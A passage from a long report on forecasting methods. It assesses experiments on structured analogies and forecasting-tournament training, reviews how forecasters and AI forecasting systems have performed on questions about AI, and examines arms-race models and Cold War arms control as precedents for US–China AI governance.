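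Most of this again comes from the question about weeks. The less expert people who used unaided judgement missed by an average of 12 weeks, and their answers varied widely. Unlike a percentage, which cannot go above 100, a number of weeks has no upper limit, so a few wild guesses can dominate the average. Thinking of a past scheme may help by ruling out such guesses. If so, analogies might help most when the quantity is open-ended, such as the number of months by which China's lag in AI changes, and when forecasters have little sense of what is normal.

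Analogies did not make the experts better at judging their own uncertainty. Each expert gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On average, these ranges contained the answer 38% of the time for unaided experts and 36% for those with analogies.

### A disguised space mission

In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami tested the methods on a much larger project. They gave business students in India a disguised description of a European mission to another planet and asked what share of its five scientific objectives it would achieve. The students chose from five bands, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The correct answer was 80%, the top of the 61–80% band.

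Students chose the right band 22.64% of the time using unaided judgement and 27.27% of the time using semi-structured analogies. Groups chose it 57.14% of the time. The researchers call the gain from analogies an improvement of about 20%, but the first two percentages fit 12 correct answers out of 53 and 12 out of 44, so the number of correct answers probably didn't change. Some students missed the later session, and if they had all been wrong the first time, accuracy would have risen without anyone changing an answer.

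The observed gap was less than 5 percentage points. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 9 points between samples of this size, even if the two sets of answers had come from different people, so the result gives almost no evidence for or against analogies.

The groups' result is more impressive. Their score of 57% is consistent with four of seven groups answering correctly. If each group had been no more likely to be right than an unaided student, the chance of four or more being right would have been about 5%. But one more wrong answer would have lowered the score to 43%.

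The larger problem is that the same students answered the same question each time. They used unaided judgement in a five-minute session, analogies in a 15-minute session two days later, and group discussion about a week after the start. By then they had more practice, more time and an internet connection. They could also have talked to each other between sessions. To separate these effects from those of the methods, the researchers would have needed other students to repeat the task with unaided judgement or use the methods in a different order.

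The internet connection may have mattered a great deal. The objectives in the description closely match those of Mars Express, which the European Space Agency launched in 2003 with a British lander, Beagle 2. Anyone who searched for those objectives could probably have found the mission and its results.

Litsiou and colleagues also asked whether the mission would find water and whether it would capture close-up images. They report that everyone correctly predicted images but no water. However, *Forecasting for Social Good* (Litsiou, Polychronakis and Nikolopoulos, 2018), an earlier version of the study, listed water as found. If the mission was Mars Express, the answer about images is doubtful too, because the description says that cameras on the lander's arm would take them, and the Mars Express lander, Beagle 2, never sent any back.

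### What groups add

In both the policy and the space experiments, groups did much better than individuals. But the policy experiment had only one interaction group, made up of five people the researchers had chosen for their high expertise. Before they talked, these five had each made forecasts with analogies, and their average error was already 64%, compared with 87% for the 20 people who used analogies alone. The discussion brought the group's error down to 43%.

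The Delphi experts were also more accurate before they received any feedback. In their first round they used unaided judgement and had an average error of 76%, compared with 95% for the main unaided group. Feedback reduced their error to 69%, so about three-quarters of Delphi's apparent advantage was already present in the first round.

It is fairer to compare the interaction group with the nine highly expert people who worked unaided, whose average error was 59%. Against them, the group's error reduction is 26%, about half the published figure. Nikolopoulos and colleagues tested their results by repeatedly leaving out a random tenth of the sample, and the same methods kept performing best. This check cannot show how a different group of five would have done, or how any of the methods would do on a third policy.

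Part of the remaining gain may come from averaging, with no need for discussion. Suppose that *n* people make forecasts *F*₁ to *Fₙ* of an outcome *A*, and that *F̄* is the average of their forecasts. Then

|*F̄* − *A*| ≤ (1/*n*) Σ |*Fᵢ* − *A*|.

The error of the average forecast is never larger than the average of the individual errors, because guesses that are too high partly cancel guesses that are too low. If two people forecast 70% and 90% and the outcome is 80%, each misses by 10 points but their average is right. The researchers scored the interaction group on its single agreed forecast and everyone else, including the Delphi experts, on their individual errors. They could have tested the value of discussion by comparing the group's forecast with the average of the 20 unaided forecasts.

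Discussion could still help people use analogies. Experts working alone recalled about one case per policy, while the interaction group pooled three cases for the laptop subsidy and four for the parents' training. In a group, someone who knows only one precedent can learn of others and of reasons to distrust the first. But in the conflict experiments, experts who discussed the cases with others were no more accurate than those who worked alone. Those experts chose their own discussion partners, whereas an experienced facilitator led the policy group through the procedure.

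A researcher needs individuals and groups, each working both with and without analogies, to separate the effect of groups from that of analogies. Neither the policy experiment nor the space experiment had groups that worked without analogies. Savio's experiment I had this design, with three groups of students using each method. He reports that accuracy improved in groups, but not whether analogies improved it further. The students had also just worked on each policy individually before discussing it in groups, so they had twice as long to think about it.

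A team forecasting the effect of chip controls could measure these gains. Each expert would first write down an unaided forecast, then list analogies and revise it, and only then join a discussion. Once the outcome is known, the team could compare the accuracy of the average unaided forecast, the average revised forecast and the forecast the group agreed on. After a few dozen questions, the team would know whether the discussions improved accuracy enough to be worth holding.

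### Larger sets of past cases

Collecting more cases also widens the evidence. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested this on private-equity investments, which are stakes in companies not listed on the stock market. A reference class of analogies gave better results than a few analogies the decision-maker knew well. This supports asking experts for long lists of cases, since a few familiar deals may have gone unusually well.

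The timing of the search for cases may also matter. McKinsey, a consulting firm, warns that people often consult outside evidence only after forming an impression of the project. They may then notice mainly the cases that support that impression. The private-equity result is a reason to gather the reference class before anyone makes a forecast.

Lovallo and colleagues also tested a method called similarity-based forecasting on film revenues. It combines a reference class with judgements of how closely each case resembles the target. One simple way to do this is to weight each past result by its similarity. In an invented example, three films took $20 million, $50 million and $200 million, and have similarity ratings of 8, 6 and 1. Their plain average is $90 million, but the weighted forecast is

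(8 × 20 + 6 × 50 + 1 × 200) ÷ (8 + 6 + 1) = $44 million.

The weights keep one barely relevant hit from dominating the forecast, while the larger set keeps it from depending on a single film.

In the film test, similarity-based forecasting beat regression models, which are statistical formulas fitted to past data. This does not show that the method beats unaided judgement. Films and investments also have plentiful records of costs and returns. Someone forecasting the effect of an AI rule may find only a few comparable rules, and for many of those nobody will have measured the effect.

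### The claim of a 40% error reduction

In *Forecasting methods and principles*, Armstrong and Green (2018) reviewed forecasting experiments to write checklists for forecasters. Litsiou and colleagues cite the review's estimate that structured analogies reduce error by 40% on average, across ten comparisons from three studies.

That is far more than most of the comparisons with unaided judgement suggest. In the conflict experiments by Green and Armstrong, accuracy rose from 32% to 46%, which meant 21% fewer wrong forecasts. The reduction was 8.4% for the two digital policies and about 7% for Savio's experts, by his preferred measure. In the space experiment, wrong answers fell from 77% to 73%, a reduction of 6%.

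Conflict experts who had at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one made 41% fewer errors than the unaided experts. But a government planning to use the method cannot assume that all its experts will have such experience.

Pooling can also mix different benchmarks, such as regression models and unaided experts. The number of comparisons can overstate the evidence, because several may come from the same participants.

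The studies of policies and projects are also not fully independent of each other. Nikolopoulos worked with Savio on this research and co-wrote the studies of air conditioners, digital policies and the space mission. The laptop subsidy probably appears in two of the studies. The results may still be right, but a test on new policies by researchers with no stake in the method would add more than another analysis of the same few cases.

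## Forecasting tournaments and the record on AI questions

The experiments on analogies asked small groups a few questions about past events, and some participants may have partly remembered the answers. Forecasting tournaments avoid both problems by asking hundreds or thousands of people about events that have not happened yet, and they score everyone by the same rule. Competitors can use history however they like, alongside news, polls and statistical models, so tournaments test forecasters well but make it hard to tell how much any single tool helped.

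### Political experts against simple rules

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock became interested in the accuracy of experts. As Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), Tetlock was struck that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock reported on about twenty years of forecasts by 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. For a typical question, they gave a probability for each of three outcomes: something would stay much the same, increase or decrease.

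Tetlock's experts did little better than random guessing, according to LeCompte's review, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock also scored some mechanical rules on the same questions. One gave each outcome its base rate, and another, simple extrapolation, predicted that recent changes would continue. The experts did not clearly beat simple extrapolation on any subject. These rules rely entirely on the past, but extrapolation uses only a country's own recent record, without comparing it with another country or era, so its success is not evidence that experts choose good precedents.

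Tetlock called experts who explained everything by one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas "foxes". The foxes were more accurate, and LeCompte notes that the hedgehogs predicted too much change. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of forecasting research, reports that the best forecasters pieced together lessons from many world views. These findings fit the advice to consider several past cases instead of one, but foxes were also more willing to change their minds, which may have mattered more.

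### An hour of training

Between 2011 and 2015 a research agency of the US intelligence services sponsored a tournament in which five university teams competed to forecast world events. Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers led one team, the Good Judgment Project, and ran experiments on their own forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, in which participants forecast 199 outcomes. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

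In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of two training modules, each about 45 minutes long, or to no training. Probability training taught them to consider reference classes, average several estimates, extend trends in quantities that change continuously, and guard against overconfidence. Scenario training taught them to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees, and avoid predicting too much change.

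Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, illustrate the value of a reference class with the American claim before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 13% of all countries (26 of 194) had such weapons, as did about 17% of those in the Middle East (3 of 18). Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the 1980s was a good reason to estimate a higher probability. But the intelligence agencies left no record of having considered a base rate, and Iraq turned out not to have the weapons.

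Chang and colleagues studied the training across all four years. The table gives the average Brier scores they reported, on the doubled scale that runs from 0 to 2.

| Year and training | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| Year 1, scenario | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| Year 2, combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| Year 3, expanded | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
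| Year 4, expanded | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

An improvement of this size is impressive for less than an hour's work, and it appeared every year. Choosing the right people had a much larger effect. For the second year, Mellers and colleagues put the top 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams. In the first week of a question, members of these teams averaged 0.25, compared with 0.46 for untrained people working alone.

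### Why the training cannot isolate the use of history

Let *r* be the effect of learning about reference classes, *o* the effect of everything else in the module, and *i* any extra effect of learning them together. The experiment measured only the total,

*r* + *o* + *i*.

The 10% total could come entirely from reference classes or entirely from the other lessons. To separate them, the researchers would have needed one group that learned only about reference classes and another that learned everything else. Chang and colleagues say they designed the training to win the tournament, not to measure each lesson's effect.

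Chang and colleagues found that in the first year, scenario training, which did not cover reference classes, improved scores as much as probability training. They counted only people who had attempted more than 30 questions. In Mellers and colleagues' larger sample, which included people who worked in teams, probability training did somewhat better. The training on reference classes may explain that difference, but so may the advice to average estimates.

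Reference classes should help most soon after a question opens, when there is little news to go on. The first year's results for people working alone fit this idea, as probability training cut their average score from 0.44 to 0.40 in a question's first week and from 0.31 to 0.29 in its last. The second year's results for teams do not fit it, because trained members scored slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week, at 0.40 against 0.38.

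Training may also have worked by making people more diligent. In the third year, trained forecasters averaged 4.27 forecasts per question and untrained ones 1.90. Someone who returns to a question more often sees more news, whether or not they think about history. Mellers and colleagues found that, in the first two years, training still helped after they controlled for the number of updates, so diligence was probably not the whole explanation.

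### What good forecasters write

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten lessons they had used in each written explanation. They ticked the box for reference classes in 580 of 6,714 explanations, or about 9%. Forecasts with that box ticked had an average score of 0.17, the best for any lesson, compared with 0.37 for those with no box ticked. Untrained people who explained their forecasts averaged 0.49.

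This is the strongest sign in the project that past cases helped, but forecasters chose when to tick the box and may have done so mainly on questions with an obvious base rate, which are often easier. Chang and colleagues label the scores as adjusted for question difficulty, which would weaken that objection. But the adjustment sets the average forecast's score at zero, and every group in this comparison scored well above zero, so the figures may be unadjusted.

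Karvetski and colleagues, including Mellers and Tetlock, used language software to analyse forecasters' written reasons. They found that the best forecasters referred to reference classes more often. These forecasters also showed more "dialectical complexity", meaning that they weighed opposing considerations, using words such as "however" and "on the other hand". fp21 notes that trained forecasters' reasons show both habits.

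The combination makes sense because a forecaster who finds a precedent should also look for reasons it might not apply, as the structured-analogies procedure requires. But skilled forecasters may simply write better explanations, and people sometimes choose a number before they think of the reasons for it.

### Adding a lesson on analogies

The original training covered reference classes but not forecasting by analogy. Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues (2020), in *Superforecasting reality check*, added it in a nine-month tournament in one EU country. They randomly assigned 314 volunteers to receive either 40 minutes of training modelled on the Good Judgment Project's, or the same training plus 8 minutes on structured analogies and 12 minutes on breaking a forecast into parts. Everyone then forecast 14 events, such as whether the United States would ask to leave the UN climate convention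 by the end of May 2017.

Each group produced one superforecaster. Among the people who stayed to the end, 20% of those with the extra training (22 of 109) and 16% of those without it (14 of 86) were consistently in the top quarter. Chance could easily produce a gap this size. Scores across the whole group were somewhat better with the extra training, which Katsagounos and colleagues treat as preliminary evidence that the training helped.

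Any gain could have come from the lesson on breaking forecasts into parts. The people who remained in each group may also have differed, because the longer course may have kept some who would otherwise have left. If the groups started with about 157 people each, 69% of the group with extra training stayed, compared with 55% of the other group. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The researchers also did not check whether anyone used analogies when making a forecast.

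### Who underestimated AI

Superforecasters built their reputation on geopolitics, where big changes are uncommon over a few months, and AI has been harder for them to forecast. In 2022 the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But in July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this only a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%.

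Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern when comparing 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but someone who assumed their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done well. The table shows some of the forecasts.

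| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
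| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| When AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. AI researchers were badly wrong about mathematics, which shows that expertise gave limited protection against error. However, Todd chose which forecasts to review, and most of them concern AI's capabilities or revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment.

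### Whether past rates of change misled superforecasters

Superforecasters may have been further off because they relied on past rates of change. Tetlock's hedgehogs had lost accuracy by predicting too much change, and the Good Judgment Project warned against the same mistake in its scenario training. People who did well in that tournament may have learned to distrust dramatic forecasts, which would make them less accurate when a technology improves unusually fast.

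Todd's account of his own errors gives the idea some support. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or slow to its earlier rate, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the two. He also underestimated how quickly scores rise when they grow by a constant proportion. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, someone who expects another 2 points every six months will forecast 8% a year later, while someone who expects it to keep doubling will forecast 16%.

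But these are Todd's reasons, and the superforecasters may have had others. Their revenue forecast doesn't seem to reflect an attachment to slow change, since reaching $90 billion by the end of 2026 would mean tripling OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue of roughly $30 billion at the end of 2025. Superforecasters may also have known less about AI, or discounted company leaders' claims as advertising. Their written reasons could help test the hypothesis. If it is right, the forecasters with the largest errors should have cited the slower trend most often.

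Even if it is right, the error was not in using the past, because the people who foresaw rapid progress were extending a trend too. They chose the recent trend or expected it to accelerate, so their disagreement with the superforecasters would be another dispute over the reference class.

### From AI progress to AI governance

Success at forecasting AI's abilities may not carry over to forecasting politics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best-known AI forecasters earned their reputations by taking trend lines seriously, and that no trend line can show whether the United States and China will negotiate. His main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. It correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into assistants and agents, and was nearly right about the size of the largest training run in 2024. It wrongly predicted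 a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others, predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

The contrast is plausible, but Nardo's evidence for it is thin. The examples come from two scenarios with the same lead author, and most of the political misses concern culture and persuasion. Only the prediction about China concerns governance in the sense of a checkable decision on who controls AI. A scenario also describes one path in detail, so a wrong prediction in it does not show how likely its writers thought that event was.

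Two California bills show how hard it can be to choose between a close precedent and a base rate. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. A year later Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which is now the state's law on safety frameworks and incident reports. A forecaster who relied on the closest precedent would have expected a second veto.

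A base rate would have worked for the second bill but not the first. Newsom vetoed about 15% of the bills that reached him in 2023 and 2024, which suggests an 85% chance that he would sign any given one. On the scale from 0 to 1, that forecast scores

0.85² ≈ 0.72 for SB 1047 and 0.15² ≈ 0.02 for SB 53.

The average is 0.37, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% both times. Two bills are far too few to judge either method.

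A more careful comparison might have led to a better forecast. SB 53 relied mainly on disclosure and drew on the work of experts whom Newsom had asked for advice when he vetoed the first bill. A forecaster who listed the differences between the bills would have had good reason to doubt that Newsom would veto the second. These differences are easy to pick out now that the outcome is known, so the example shows how analogy could help but not that it would have helped at the time.

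### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters, so a government or company could use them for questions about AI policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, combines dataset questions, about how a published series of figures will change, with market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. AI systems matched the superforecasters first on dataset questions, which the institute thinks may suit AI systems because they involve looking up data and establishing base rates.

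Superforecasters last took part in 2024, so comparing them with newer systems depends on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, raises a different problem with the market questions. ForecastBench gives competitors the market's current price, which is already a good forecast. By 11 August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters it had tested had scored worse than the price, and none had clearly beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number tested. A system could therefore do well on these questions largely by copying the market price, which would be little help in forecasting an AI bill that has no market.

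Competitions against current human forecasters avoid the problem of the old baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. Individually, professionals still took the top four places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in the separate Metaculus Cup, bots held five of the top ten places in August 2026, including first. De Neufville works with a company that makes such bots, but the rankings are public.

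Parity on ordinary questions does not show how well AI can forecast a policy's effects. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. A legislator needs such a forecast to estimate how much a new export rule would change China's lag in AI. The forecast is hard to score because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule.

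### Testing the use of past cases

Successful bots often search for past cases. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of analyses by Metaculus and others, describes a survey of 39 bot-makers from a tournament in autumn 2025. About a third of the prize winners had their bots look up similar questions that had already resolved, while none of the other respondents did. Among the winners, 40% of the top 15 calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half.

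Winning bots also typically ran a language model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 times for non-winners, so their use of past cases may have been just one part of a more thorough design. Among the winners, looking up similar questions made little difference to the score.

A developer can separate these effects much more easily with a bot than with a person. The same bot can answer a question twice, once with instructions to list, rate and weigh past cases and once without, and the first attempt need not affect the second. Researchers have already tested other components this way. In a live test, AIA Forecaster's Brier score was 3.6 times as high when its developers removed its ability to search for information.

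None of the experiments on structured analogies described so far asked about AI laws or treaties, and this design would make it practical to do so on a large scale. Suppose that using past cases lowers the Brier score by 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 1, about as much as training did in the Good Judgment Project's first year. Suppose also that the gain varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.15, an invented but reasonable figure. With *n* independent questions, the margin of error on the average gain is

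1.96 × 0.15 ÷ √*n*,

which falls to 0.02 at about 216 questions.

US state legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, so there would be plenty of questions. However, most bills fail, and both versions of the bot would learn little from repeatedly predicting failure. The researchers would do better to choose bills that have already passed one chamber, and to include regulators' deadlines and international meetings. They should also have people answer some of the same questions, because a system that can recall thousands of precedents may not benefit from the procedure in the same way as an expert who can think of two.

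## The parallel with arms races and arms control

A person or a bot looking for precedents for how the United States and China will handle AI will soon arrive at the cold war, which suggests two forecasts. In one, each rival builds because the other does, and the race may end in war. In the other, the rivals accept limits, as Washington and Moscow did from 1963 on.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker, described arms races mathematically in the 1930s. If *x* and *y* are the amounts of arms that two rivals hold, they change at the rates

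d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*.

The terms *ky* and *lx* represent each side's reaction to its rival's arms. The terms *ax* and *by* represent how much cost restrains each side, which increases with the arms it already has. The constants *g* and *h* represent grievances, which lead a side to arm even against an unarmed rival.

Arms stop changing when both rates are zero. For the first side this happens at

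*x* = (*bg* + *kh*) ÷ (*ab* − *kl*),

and the rivals settle there only if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning that the drag of cost outweighs the reactions. Suppose that *a* and *b* are 2, *k* and *l* are 1, and *g* and *h* are 3. Each side then settles at 3. If *k* and *l* rise to 3, *kl* is 9 while *ab* is still 4, so each increase provokes a larger one and the race speeds up without limit. Grievances do not appear in the stability condition. Removing one lowers the level at which a stable rivalry settles, but it does not make an unstable rivalry stable.

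Richardson tested the model on the years before the First World War. If the two sides are alike, adding the equations gives

d(*x* + *y*)/d*t* = (*k* − *a*)(*x* + *y*) + (*g* + *h*),

so the yearly increase in combined arms should form a straight line when plotted against the total. The defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from about £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the yearly increases fell almost exactly on a line with a slope of 0.73. A positive slope means that *k* exceeds *a*, so the race was unstable. The fit is striking, but it rests on four yearly increases from one race, and Richardson already knew how that race had ended.

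Lewis Fry Richardson said that his equations for arms races described what people would do if they did not stop to think. A forecaster who uses them has to judge whether the governments in question will stop to think.

### What the terms would measure in AI

For nuclear weapons, *x* could be warheads or military spending. For AI it could be computing power, the ability of the best model or the number of military systems, and these measures give different results. In an opinion article, *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) puts China's domestic production of AI computing power at about 4% of America's, but the lead of American laboratories at only six to twelve months. A forecaster could therefore see one dominant power or a close race, depending on whether *x* is chip production or model ability.

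The reaction terms are even harder to estimate. American companies build data centres to beat one another and to serve customers, as well as to stay ahead of China. If a company would have built the same data centre without a Chinese rival, the spending does not belong in *ky*. To look for the reaction, a forecaster could check whether American plans grow more after a strong Chinese model appears than in other months.

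Rivalry between companies also changes the stability condition. If *n* identical laboratories each react with strength *k* to every one of the others, the race is stable only when

*a* > (*n* − 1)*k*.

With *a* at 2 and *k* at 1, a race between two laboratories stabilises, but a race among four does not. Adding laboratories makes less difference if each one responds only to the leader.

Cost restrains AI less than it restrains weapons, because AI models, unlike warheads, can bring in revenue. But that revenue may not cover the costs. Mahmood reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, and that Chinese AI shares fell 40% between June and the start of November 2026. If investors lose patience, *a* rises and the race can slow without any treaty. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) mentions long-standing grievances over trade and Taiwan, which would divide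 the two governments even if neither had any AI.

The rivals in Richardson's model can respond only by arming themselves, but the United States can slow China's progress directly by withholding chips. The model has no term for this important move. Export controls may also increase China's determination to make its own chips, which would raise *l* or *h*.

Most specialists whose work Hatz reviewed do not call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Some combine the arms-race model with models of races to patent an invention. In one such model, by Stafford and colleagues, spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. Closely matched rivals are also especially dangerous in that model. Richardson's equations leave out both effects.

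### How often arms races ended in war

The political scientist Michael Wallace published the best-known count in 1979. He took 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 and used the growth of each side's military spending over the previous ten years to decide whether an arms race had preceded each one. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes with an arms race and 3 of the other 71.

Erich Weede and other critics objected that Wallace had counted each pair of enemies in the world wars separately. Germany's war against Britain, France and Russia, for example, was counted as several cases of an arms race ending in war. Those cases are not independent of one another, and neither are forecasts by experts who all read the same description of a conflict.

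Paul Diehl recounted the cases in 1983, merging disputes that belonged to the same war and counting a build-up only if both sides had raised military spending by at least 8% a year for three years. By his count, war followed 3 of the 12 disputes with a build-up and 10 of the other 74. Susan Sample later found that build-ups made escalation more likely among great powers before the Second World War, but not afterwards. A forecaster might therefore reasonably give little weight to the older cases when both rivals have nuclear weapons, as the United States and China do.

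Graham Allison based his Thucydides Trap on a different count. In *Destined for War* (2017), he listed 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and found that 12 ended in war. Steve Chan and other critics argue that this result depends on which cases he chose and how he labelled them. Japan, for example, was nowhere near overtaking the United States when it attacked in 1941. Allison's list also has no fixed rule for when a rivalry begins and ends, so another historian could merge or divide several of the cases.

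The table applies Laplace's correction for small samples to each count.

| Set of cases | Ended in war | Simple share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace: disputes after an arms race | 23 of 28 | 82% | 80% |
| Wallace: other disputes | 3 of 71 | 4% | 5% |
| Diehl: disputes after a mutual build-up | 3 of 12 | 25% | 29% |
| Diehl: other disputes | 10 of 74 | 14% | 14% |
| Allison: all power transitions | 12 of 16 | 75% | 72% |
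| Allison: transitions since 1945 | 0 of 2 | 0% | 25% |

Wallace put the chance of war after an arms race at 80% and Diehl put it at 29%, because they defined a case differently. The choice between their estimates affects a forecast more than anything a forecaster could learn about AI from the cases. Even the stronger correlation Wallace found does not prove that arms races cause wars, since governments that expect a war also buy weapons.

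None of these figures is the probability of a war between the United States and China by a given date. Wallace and Diehl start from a serious military dispute, which may never occur. Allison's rivalries lasted for decades. If a 75% chance of war were spread evenly over 50 years, the yearly risk *h* would satisfy

(1 − *h*)⁵⁰ = 0.25,

which makes *h* about 2.7%, or roughly 5% over two years. War is also the wrong outcome for most questions about AI governance. Someone forecasting a treaty needs to know how often rivals signed one.

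### The uses that Hatz defends

Hatz searched for works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found 43. She sorts them into four problem areas:

- Some study the first years of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed attempts at international control after the war.
- Others deal with strategy between rival powers. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, propose that the threat of sabotage against data centres could deter any state from seeking to dominate through AI, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack.
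- A large group designs international institutions and agreements, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.
- The most recent group looks at domestic safety rules and borrows from the regulation of nuclear power stations, aircraft and medicines.

Hatz defends the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons against critics who say the two differ too much for it to help. Hatz argues that nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps identify policies that will fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Researchers can also learn from the differences, for example by showing why a policy that worked for uranium would not work for software.

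This is a good defence of the analogy as a source of ideas, but a forecaster who wants a probability still needs the causes to match. Hatz acknowledges that history does not directly show what would have happened otherwise, and that some lessons come from a single case. Her selection also favours the analogy, because she included only works that engage closely with nuclear history and make recommendations for AI. This leaves out writers who considered the comparison and abandoned it.

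### Verification in 1946 and 1963

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons began while only one country had them. In early 1946 a group of American advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, considered whether inspectors could enforce a ban. They concluded that inspection alone would fail, because mines and plants for peaceful nuclear power could also supply material for bombs, and inspectors would have to work out each owner's intentions. The group proposed that an international authority should own the mines and dangerous plants. Inspectors would then only have to find dangerous plants the authority did not own, since their existence alone would break the rules.

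Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. His version added that no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and that the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before controls were set up. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Soviet opposition then kept the plan from taking effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

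The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign inspectors while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is included in Hatz's review, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to reject any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead. Growing mistrust over Europe also contributed to the plan's failure, so a fairer plan might have failed too.

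American, British and Soviet negotiators had been discussing a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958, and by 1963 they were arguing over how many inspections to allow each year. Instruments outside a country could detect explosions in the air but could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. It had once asked for about 20 visits a year and came down to seven. Nikita Khrushchev, who suspected that the inspectors would be spies, offered two or three.

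A simple calculation shows what they were arguing about. Suppose that a country has *N* unexplained tremors in a year, *t* of them secret tests, and that inspectors visit *m* at random. Their chance of finding at least one test is

1 − C(*N* − *t*, *m*) ÷ C(*N*, *m*),

where C(*N*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* sites from *N*. With 100 tremors and a single test, seven visits have a 7% chance of success and three have a 3% chance. With ten tests, the chances are 53% and 27%. Real inspectors would do better by visiting the most suspicious sites first. Still, neither number would reliably have caught a single test, while a government planning a long series would have had good reason to care about the difference.

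American and Soviet negotiators never agreed on how many on-site inspections to allow each year to check for underground nuclear tests. In the summer of 1963 they left underground tests out of the treaty and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect for itself. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both sides went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

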